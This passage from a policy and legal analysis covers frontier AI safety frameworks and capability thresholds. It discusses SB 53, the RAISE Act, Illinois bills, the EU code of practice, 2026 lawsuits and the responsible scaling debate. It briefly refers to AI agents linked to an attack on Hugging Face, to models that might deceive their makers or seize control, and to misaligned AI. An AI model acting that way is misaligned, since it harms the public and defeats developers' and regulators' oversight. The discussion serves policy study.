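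New York nearly imposed a duty that applied regardless of a developer's thresholds. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with verbatim language from SB 53, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. She signed the original that month and the amendment in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), no longer contains the prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Without the prohibition, a New York court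 has to look to general law for any duty to hold back a model that is below its developer's thresholds but still too dangerous to release.

The laws contain one small safe harbor. A developer can satisfy California's and New York's incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state has recognized one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state senate passed, extends this option to the entire act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the federal standard would also have to require equally strict audits. The safe harbor protects a developer only against the state's own penalties.

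### Penalties for breaking a self-written promise

A large developer violates SB 53 if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is the law's main achievement, but it also makes precise promises riskier for developers than vague ones.

Suppose two developers each give outside testers ten days with a new model. The one that had promised thirty days has broken the law, but the one that had promised to seek outside input where appropriate hasn't. When the first company next revises its framework, its lawyers will probably suggest the second company's wording. Stelling and colleagues scored firm commitments higher than tentative ones, but this part of the law gives developers a reason to prefer tentative ones.

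Several things limit the incentive. A developer must address every topic on the state's list, so it can't leave out thresholds. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The fines are also small, since the $1 million maximum is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises would probably hurt it more than the fine.

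According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), SB 53 lets the government trust companies to design their own risk management while giving it ways to check their claims. The report leaves some choices to California as it puts the law into practice, including how detailed the frameworks must be. Requiring a lot of detail would remove much of the advantage developers get from keeping their frameworks vague.

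A developer also takes less legal risk by changing its framework than by violating it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could raise a threshold, release a model that exceeds the old one, and explain the change afterward. The explanation would at least be on record, and the developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

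A developer that honestly misjudges a model's abilities may break no rule. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer runs all the tests it promised and wrongly concludes that its model is below a threshold, it has probably complied. The exemption is sensible, because companies would publish less without it, but the law then does little to make anyone account for the tests' error rates.

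#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which had taken effect about five weeks before the model's release. OpenAI's framework is ambiguous about whether this model required safeguards against misalignment, and SB 53 makes that a legal question.

The good-faith exemption covers statements, not failures to comply. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not automatically excuse the company, though that belief might reduce a penalty that depends on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so the group's accusation is in effect a request for the state to act. Employees who assess catastrophic risks may know more about possible violations than any outside group, and SB 53 protects them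 from retaliation if they report one.

#### What an auditor can check

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and it must let the auditor see unredacted documents. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that the audit also covers the developer's internal controls.

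The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its framework but doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 80 percent on a weapons test and its model scores 75. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test as promised, recorded the score accurately and sent it to the right executives. The model still passes even if a prudent threshold would have been 50 percent. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the law, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky.

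NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input", so vague wording protects a developer from its auditor as well as from the attorney general. The industry group TechNet told legislators that even this audit would involve "highly subjective determinations", because no national standards exist for AI safety. Judging the thresholds as well would be much more subjective, so it is reasonable to begin with the narrower audit. But a clean audit may then look like an endorsement of thresholds the auditor had no authority to question.

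### The Illinois bill that offered a shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, is the clearest attempt so far to turn a published safety document into legal protection. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on the model at release. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human involvement.

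The protocol had to describe the developer's thresholds, how the developer would tell whether a model had reached one, and what it might do if one had. The bill set no minimum standard for any of this. A developer could also have been protected after releasing a model above its threshold, as long as its protocol allowed the release. So the bill would have rewarded developers for having thresholds and following their own rules about them, whether or not a model had reached one.

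The shield would have mattered most in cases of carelessness. Suppose a developer follows its protocol and uses only a cheap written exam to test whether its model can help with biological weapons, and the model then helps someone kill 500 people. Under ordinary law, the victims' families could argue that a careful developer would have run better tests. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, and recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. The shield would not have applied if the model had helped kill 60 people, so the developer would have had more protection in the larger disaster.

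Some models could have qualified without new documents. The bill waived both conditions if the developer didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially, in its capabilities or its risk of critical harm, from one it had already evaluated. The bill required the developer to have evaluated the older model, but not to have found it safe. Resemblance to an earlier product would have been enough to block a lawsuit under the bill, although it was not enough in *Lohr*.

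A developer with a protocol could also have met the conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The conditions did not require good results from the evaluation, though releasing a model after a very bad result might well have been reckless.

OpenAI had proposed something similar to California six months earlier. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It did not ask for immunity from lawsuits by injured people, a much larger benefit that SB 3444 attached to the same two options.

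#### Support, opposition and a change of position

Wired reported in April that OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, according to Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*. OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. A few days later, Anthropic publicly opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, an early version of SB 315.

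Law professors also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that the bill therefore set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that the bill would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

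In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that it did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said it had supported the bill as a step toward consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

That explanation is hard to accept, because developers had to publish safety documents only if they wanted the shield's protection. Without the shield, the bill would have required almost nothing of them. The sponsor had also called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". However, OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, which has no such shield and requires audits, so its change of position had some substance.

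SB 3444 never got out of committee. *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's official record, shows four successive deadlines, the last on 22 May, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, where it has stayed. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. The episode shows that at least one leading developer was willing to support a bill that would have made its safety documents a legal defense, and that the idea was unpopular enough for the company to disown it within weeks.

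### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, whatever thresholds the developer has chosen. Developers can show that they comply by relying on a code of practice published in July 2025. Those who don't sign it have to find another adequate way to show compliance.

Following the code is useful evidence of compliance with the AI Act, but it doesn't fully protect a developer. The Act gives stronger protection to developers who follow official European standards, because it presumes that they comply, but those standards don't exist yet for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets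 a fine, so signing may reduce the penalty.

#### When a developer may proceed

Under the code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the model's systemic risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The code is stricter than the three state laws because the developer must find the risks acceptable before it can go ahead.

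A signatory to the code writes its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, usually as tiers of capability with a margin for error. A developer whose model is well below the relevant tier will probably judge the risk acceptable. The code therefore comes closer than the state laws to using a capability threshold as permission to deploy. But a signatory must also look for risks beyond the code's standard list, justify its criteria and send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it. A low score on a weapons test does not show that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable.

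#### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must do no better than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks. The developer also must not foresee any materially different route to harm, or know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The main difference under the lighter rules is that the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

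This reduces testing for models that look less dangerous, so it could speed up some releases. It is much more careful than the waiver in SB 3444, which applied whether or not the older model's risks were acceptable. But like Anthropic's practice of relying on earlier findings, it can pass an old mistake on to new models. A small model might also match the reference model's benchmark scores and be better at something the benchmarks don't measure. The developer has to consider that possibility, but no outside evaluator has to check.

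The code doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits by injured people either. A revised EU product liability directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under national laws based on it, people can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the company was careless. A court can consider whether the company met safety requirements, but signing the code doesn't settle whether a product was defective. SB 3444 would have given signatories of the code more protection from lawsuits in Illinois than the code gives them in Europe.

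### Federal preemption

Congress could override, or preempt, the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but such an order can't cancel a state law. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* contrasted Illinois's passage of SB 315 with the industry's failed attempts to get sweeping federal preemption.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still have regulated how people deploy AI.

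Unlike any state's law, the draft would also have had licensed auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were *adequate*, not just whether the developer had followed its own framework. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft did not force companies to obey the auditors, but one of Trahan's aides said that a later version would, which would let an outsider reject a threshold as too high. Safety groups still disagreed about whether this was worth the loss of state laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer predicted that House Democrats and Republican leaders would probably stop the draft.

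Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would apply to models above and below a capability threshold, so it would weaken the claim that a threshold licenses the deployment of models below it. The power to block models could strengthen that claim, because a developer would argue that the government had in effect approved any model it examined and chose not to block.

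The courts' answer would depend on the wording of the statute and on what the regulator had done. In *Riegel*, Congress had displaced state "requirements", and the Supreme Court read that word to include lawsuits by injured people. In the propeller case, Congress had displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the Court let the lawsuit continue, partly because another clause preserved such suits. A thorough federal review of each model, backed by a broad preemption clause, could give developers the kind of protection Medtronic had. An unused power to block models would be more like the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards, which did not block the lawsuit.

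### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two lawsuits filed within days of each other will test some of these questions. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

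The companies may reply that they comply with SB 53 and that California has chosen disclosure over prohibition. California's Supreme Court considered this kind of defense in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) and held that nobody can use the unfair competition law against conduct that the legislature has permitted, but that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. SB 53 neither prohibits nor permits the release of a below-threshold model, and it leaves other legal duties in place. Compliance alone therefore seems unlikely to defeat the suit.

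The nonprofits have harder problems. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which is difficult if the harm is a future catastrophe. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole line of research under a general business law. If the case failed for either reason, that would not mean the companies' thresholds had protected them.

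California's own suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns harm that has already happened. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The agents were probably below OpenAI's Critical threshold, where its framework's strictest requirements begin. If the case depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, the company can offer its compliance with the framework as evidence, while the state can point out that OpenAI was not monitoring every test run in which models used tools. The court would then have to decide whether a careful developer would have monitored them all, even if its framework didn't require it.

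## Whether publishing thresholds makes further deployment look acceptable

A published threshold could also help a company outside court, by leading regulators, customers and voters to accept models below it. People who work on AI risk argued about this within weeks of Anthropic's first policy in September 2023, and again in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Many of them knew one another, and several worked for Anthropic. Their exchanges are fairly good evidence of how thresholds affected the AI safety community, but poor evidence of how the public sees them.

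### The critics' case

Critics objected to the name "Responsible Scaling Policy". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), Oliver Habryka, whose organization runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the phrase implies a company can scale (train larger models with more computation) responsibly and should keep scaling by default. He expected most people to hear only that the company was being responsible. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would state when they would stop and when they would resume. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, agreed that the name was misleading but doubted that this mattered much. The objection applies mainly to Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose more neutral names.

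The burden of proof matters more than the name. If companies had to stop by default, a developer would need to show that its next model was safe before building it, whereas an if-then rule lets the developer continue until tests show danger. Simeon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, argued in 2023 that ordinary risk management puts the burden on the developer, which must decide how much risk is tolerable and then show that its risk is below that level. In his view, a developer that can't show this because nobody understands the system well enough has failed to meet that burden.

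Campos pointed out that Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could survive on its own in the outside world, without specifying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, allow a reactor design no more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage. Campos informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew about level 3 models, and some put the yearly chance that such a model would cause human extinction above 1 percent, or even at 5 percent. Humanity's survival in the year and a half since Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards is little evidence against such estimates, because even at 5 percent a year the chance of surviving that long would be about 93 percent.

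The burden-of-proof objection fits Anthropic's policies from October 2024 less well, because they required a positive case for each fully assessed model. It still fits frameworks whose rules start only when a model reaches a threshold.

A 2025 review by Collman and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of AI companies, showed how a framework's wording can make a company's opinion look like a fact. The reviewers quoted sentences from the frameworks and added the missing words in braces. For instance, they inserted "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 Standard was "appropriate for all of our current models". They also objected that companies treat any risk their frameworks leave out as low enough to ignore, without justifying this. The three reviewers expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so few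 frameworks could have satisfied them, but their point about wording holds even if they are wrong about that.

The critics' biggest fear was that politicians who wanted to do something about AI would settle for frameworks instead of a halt or strict regulation. Campos predicted that policymakers would struggle to tell a strong framework from a weak one, and would accept the weak one because it seemed to offer safety without slowing anybody down. He suggested calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and having each one link to the rules its publisher thought would be sufficient. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

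Habryka feared that the policy would get critics "off of Anthropic's back" and then never amount to much. By then, he thought, many safety researchers would depend too heavily on AI companies for their careers to withdraw their support.

In a discussion with Habryka, Greenblatt gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would work out tests and some specific safeguards for its next level, ASL-4, within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 in that time. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, before the two years were up, so the forecast can't be strictly scored. But the company never fully defined its ASL-4 safeguards, which is close to what Habryka feared.

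### The defenders' case

Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if companies developed sufficiently advanced systems soon. He supported promises to pause under stated conditions because few people shared his view. People who find such risks far-fetched, expect safety research to keep up, or mainly want the United States to stay ahead might agree to such promises, though they would not agree to pause now.

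Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might treat frameworks as enough, but he considered this risk fairly low. He argued that politicians who wanted strict rules would treat the companies' promises as a minimum, and that if politicians didn't want strict rules, the promises would be better than nothing. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He has worked at Anthropic full-time since January 2025.

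Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the first policy, argued that frameworks were a better way to get a pause than demanding one outright. He wrote that campaigners for a pause were not asking for any particular policy, whereas companies can adopt a framework and governments can copy it. He also argued that companies find it easier to give up possible future profits than present ones.

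Under the plan Hubinger described, companies would promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain capabilities, and governments would turn those promises into law. Researchers would learn to examine a model's inner workings well enough to rule out that it was deceiving its makers. A company whose model might be able to seize control would then have to pass such an examination or stop. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause that March, replied that the competitive reasons a company has not to stop would also give it reason to restart early if it paused only until it felt safe.

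The most careful defense is *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). Paul Christiano, who founded the research center where METR began, thought that very good policies might cut catastrophic risk tenfold, but he didn't consider them a substitute for regulation. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he expected them to make regulation harder, but he expected them to make it easier. In the discussions he had seen, the likely alternative to a framework was less action. He also conceded that the word "responsible" could give a false sense of security, and that people could reasonably refuse to call a 1 percent risk of extinction responsible.

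Christiano also wrote that the current risk was low enough for companies to defend continuing development if they had a good enough plan for detecting growing danger and responding to it. This comes close to the license claim, because it makes a good framework part of the justification for further development. He and the critics therefore agree that frameworks can make development look more acceptable, but they disagree about whether the frameworks companies actually publish should have that effect.

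### The reassessment of 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Karnofsky reviewed what the policies had achieved against three original goals:

- **Pushing companies to build safeguards.** Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy, because the work needed many teams with other priorities. He was less sure about security, where the focus on protecting weights may have drawn effort away from many smaller improvements. The ASL-4 goals seemed so far out of reach that the urgency disappeared.
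- **Testing practices that could become law.** Several laws now require a framework. Karnofsky thought that none came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.
- **Building agreement about the risks.** He saw some success. As models did better on tests of dangerous capabilities, companies acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards. Anthropic, at least, also published more about its risk assessments.

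Karnofsky added that a voluntary pause had never been one of the main goals. He wished the first policy had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would stop on its own.

Anthropic's staff had helped create that impression. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Thezvi quotes Hubinger's reply that the conditions were "very clear" and that he was disappointed in such "exceedingly lazy takes". An employee was using the published conditions to dismiss someone who wanted a firmer promise, which is the best-documented example of what the critics feared.

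Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had said only that the policy contained clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but a listener deciding whether to trust Anthropic would probably not have noticed the difference. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky couldn't recall hearing such promises, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had always described the policy more cautiously.

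Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, accused Anthropic more broadly of using its commitments to undermine critics, recruit staff who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones, as thezvi reports. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He thought Hubinger's comment was a bad example but expected that similar dismissals had happened, and he agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also wrote that the first policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, which he thought showed poor judgment. But he denied that the purpose was to head off regulation, saying the company had hoped to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

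Thomas's admissions are stronger evidence than the critics' complaints, because he had a strong reason to defend his employer. He also wrote that from January 2025 Anthropic's staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0. So for about a year, outsiders judged Anthropic partly by a promise that people inside the company were already considering dropping.

Hubinger now advises people to put less weight on his original argument because it depended on frameworks becoming regulation, which he considers extremely unlikely. Only the beginning of his 2023 scenario has come true. Companies published frameworks, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring large developers to do so, but none of these states requires a developer to stop at a threshold.

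Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy just because it had promised to. Habryka called the policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold it accountable for breaking its word. Thezvi praised Anthropic for admitting the change early, but argued that the change had made future promises by AI companies harder to believe.

Karnofsky worries that a strong reaction to every retreat makes companies afraid to correct bad rules. Thezvi answers that the threat of public anger was what enforced the commitments. That is mostly right, because a company faces few other penalties for breaking a voluntary promise. Thezvi also promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The pause on general releases that Anthropic announced in November might eventually qualify, though no threshold required it.

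### Did frameworks displace stronger rules?

In February 2026 Habryka declared if-then commitments "dead" and called the effort behind them a huge waste. He would rather that effort had gone into measures that slow AI development directly, such as liability for harm or limits on new data centers. Karnofsky replied that politicians had shown even less interest in slowing AI than in conditional rules.

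Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed about the frameworks' results. Karnofsky pointed to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice as laws and rules that drew on frameworks, while Habryka considered the EU's AI Act closer to the direct regulation he favored. Both have a point, because the code relies on tiers that developers define, while the Act's duties don't depend on a developer's thresholds.

Part of the disagreement is about how many people and how much money the frameworks drew from other AI safety work. Habryka guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had moved to plans based on conditional commitments. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, answered that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. She accepted that she had overstated her case after another participant listed more than a dozen with earlier ties to the field. Habryka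 had first described most of Anthropic's safety work as oriented around the policy, but he later put its influence at perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the company's work. The frameworks clearly absorbed a good deal of effort, but nobody has measured how much, or what the same people would otherwise have done.

To show that frameworks displaced a law, critics would need to identify one that would probably have passed without them. The timing makes displacement possible, since Karnofsky himself thinks the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak when the first frameworks appeared. But those prospects could have faded for many other reasons, including changes of government and fear of falling behind China.

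Habryka cites California's SB 1047 as an example of direct liability. The bill would have required large developers to write safety protocols and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that the companies' own frameworks made a law unnecessary. The bill's protocols also resembled those frameworks, which may therefore have helped its drafters as well as its opponents.

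### What rivals take from one another

Anthropic's first policy probably raised standards elsewhere. OpenAI published its framework three months later and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and thezvi credits Anthropic with prompting both. But once several companies have frameworks, each can point to the weakest one as normal practice. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival's, and courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care.

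Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in 2026 that "if all of our competitors are transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risk, the company was committed to doing as well as they do or better. Thezvi objects that this sets the standard at the level of the least responsible major rival. Anthropic could still choose to do much better, and thezvi expects it to.

Karnofsky used to expect AI companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and he expected that wording to improve their conduct. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work, and other companies to copy whatever parts of it outsiders can see. On this theory, a detailed risk report from Anthropic puts pressure on OpenAI to publish one too.

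That could work if outsiders can tell a good report from an empty one and care about the difference. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's policy doesn't force its reports to be good, and that the pressure on others depends on how worried people are about AI. One reader replied that if no company promises to prove its risks are low before releasing a model, releasing without proof will become standard practice. Karnofsky answers this kind of worry by saying that no leading company would have paused for long on its own anyway, so admitting it does little harm. That may be true of a pause, but a company could still be willing to do the tests and publish the argument.

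### Thresholds as a standard for critics

A written threshold also gives people something to hold a company to. Greenblatt wanted written policies partly because they would make it easier for employees to object internally or blow the whistle. Karnofsky describes a mild version of this at Anthropic. After the company published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, staff discussing a change to those safeguards often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk.

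Outside groups have used the documents in a similar way. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared Anthropic's original policy with the British government's guidance and recommended that AI companies define risk thresholds that others can verify. Stelling and colleagues could grade twelve companies because all twelve had published policies. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depends on a few sentences in OpenAI's framework. Legislators in three states then made developers' own frameworks enforceable by the state. Christiano predicted in 2023 that published policies would become a focus for debate and pressure, and this part of the defenders' case has held up well.

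Published conditions also let people test predictions. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would eventually force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 its probability of a pause was near zero, according to thezvi.

Journalists also used the old promise. The Wall Street Journal's headline on version 3.0 was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and Time reported that the company had dropped its policy's central pledge. Reporters could describe the change as a retreat only because Anthropic had put the original promise in writing. The coverage embarrassed Anthropic, but the company did not reverse its decision.

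This kind of accountability is harshest for companies that promise the most. One of thezvi's readers was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. If other companies conclude that making promises exposes them to punishment, they will promise less. State laws that penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks create a similar incentive.

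When a company replaces thresholds with regular reports, critics also lose a clear moment to object. thezvi reports that Chris Painter of METR liked the greater openness of Anthropic's new policy but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold provides such a moment for the dangers it covers. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks in April 2026, so critics could not have accused it of ignoring one.

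### The lack of evidence about public attitudes

Almost all of this evidence comes from a few dozen people who had followed AI safety for years. None of them tested whether hearing about a threshold makes ordinary people or officials more willing to accept a model, and there is very little direct evidence on that question.

One of Karnofsky's readers in 2023 cited surveys that suggested considerable public support for an enforced global pause. If the surveys were right, the first frameworks had not yet made further development acceptable to the public, but most respondents had probably never heard of them. Another reader doubted that this support would last if the pause also stopped the production of advanced chips, since that would eliminate many jobs and hurt the stock market.

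The evidence about officials is a little better but mixed. Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions is that officials care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and that they more readily require what companies already do. This suggests that frameworks can shape what officials consider reasonable, though he works for a company with a stake in those discussions. But the Illinois legislature did not pass the bill that would have given developers legal protection for following their own published protocols, so publishing a protocol did not earn developers that much trust there.

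A fairly cheap experiment could test whether publishing thresholds makes deployment look more acceptable. Researchers would describe the same model to three groups of people. The first group would get only the description, the second would also be told that the model had tested below its danger threshold, and the third would be told both this and that the developer had written the threshold. With about 1,600 people in each group, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share who would allow the release. If the threshold reassured only people who weren't told who had written it, its effect on public acceptance would depend largely on how companies and journalists described it.

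## Whether models below a threshold should carry further duties

Tests can miss a dangerous capability, and thresholds leave out some dangers. One response is to give every model further duties, whatever its test results. But most safety regulators exempt some cases, and they have good reasons.

### The case for a permitted zone

Expert scrutiny of AI models is scarce, and exempting weak models leaves more of it for those that might be dangerous. Suppose a testing body has 100 weeks of specialists' time a year, and developers release 20 models, only two of which could plausibly be dangerous. Splitting the time equally gives each model five weeks, while exempting the 18 weak ones gives the other two 50 weeks each. According to Williams and Freund, for example, Anthropic argues that broader outside review of its Risk Reports isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist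 to do it.

A month of testing also delays whatever good a model would do, and if the model is harmless, the testing makes nobody safer. Small developers are affected most, because they may have nobody who can run specialist tests, and they need to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend money training it.

Rules that exempt nothing can also lose people's respect. Staff who must write a full safety argument for a chatbot weaker than last year's will probably treat it as paperwork, and they may bring the same attitude to a later model that needs one. The Nimrod safety case went wrong partly because the people involved already believed the aircraft was safe. They were mistaken, so the case is also a reason not to exempt something just because everyone considers it safe.

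The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the general case for exemption in a policy statement printed in the Federal Register (1990). Smoke detectors, for example, contain a little radioactive material but aren't subject to continuing regulatory controls once people buy them. The NRC argued that controlling all radioactive material as strictly as the most hazardous kinds would waste limited resources and could deprive people of useful products. It also argued that the reduction in risk would be very small compared with the risk from the natural radiation people already receive.

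*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risk at sites where a major accident could happen into three regions. An operator must reduce an "intolerable" risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, it must show for its own site that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The lowest region, "broadly acceptable" risk, has an upper limit of a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year. Based on figures from the consultancy Risktec, that limit is a hundredth of the highest tolerable risk for the public and a thousandth of the highest for workers.

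An operator whose risk is broadly acceptable still has duties. It is exempt only from making a special case, which requires more demanding proof. It can rely on codes, standards and established good practice instead, but it must show that these are up to date and relevant to what it does. Similarly, the developer of a weak AI model might have to follow standard precautions without running an uplift trial.

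HSE's "broadly acceptable" region is hard to apply to AI. An operator has to show that the yearly risk of death is below one in a million, whereas a rule-out finding concerns only one capability. The figure is also a limit on the risk to each individual, which suits a chemical plant better than a product that can affect people worldwide. If everyone on Earth faced that risk from AI, we would expect about 8,000 deaths a year. HSE has separate criteria for accidents that could kill many people at once, and a limit for AI would need similar criteria.

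### Limits that are not targets

Radiation protection has long followed a stricter principle. US nuclear operators must keep doses below a legal maximum and must also keep trying to reduce them to a level "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

The ALARA principle is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose is. On that assumption, a worker who receives half the dose limit has half the risk of one who receives all of it, and halving the dose again is worthwhile if it is cheap. The definition in the Federal Register calls for "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures low, taking into account technology, cost and the benefits of the activity, so ALARA doesn't require unlimited spending.

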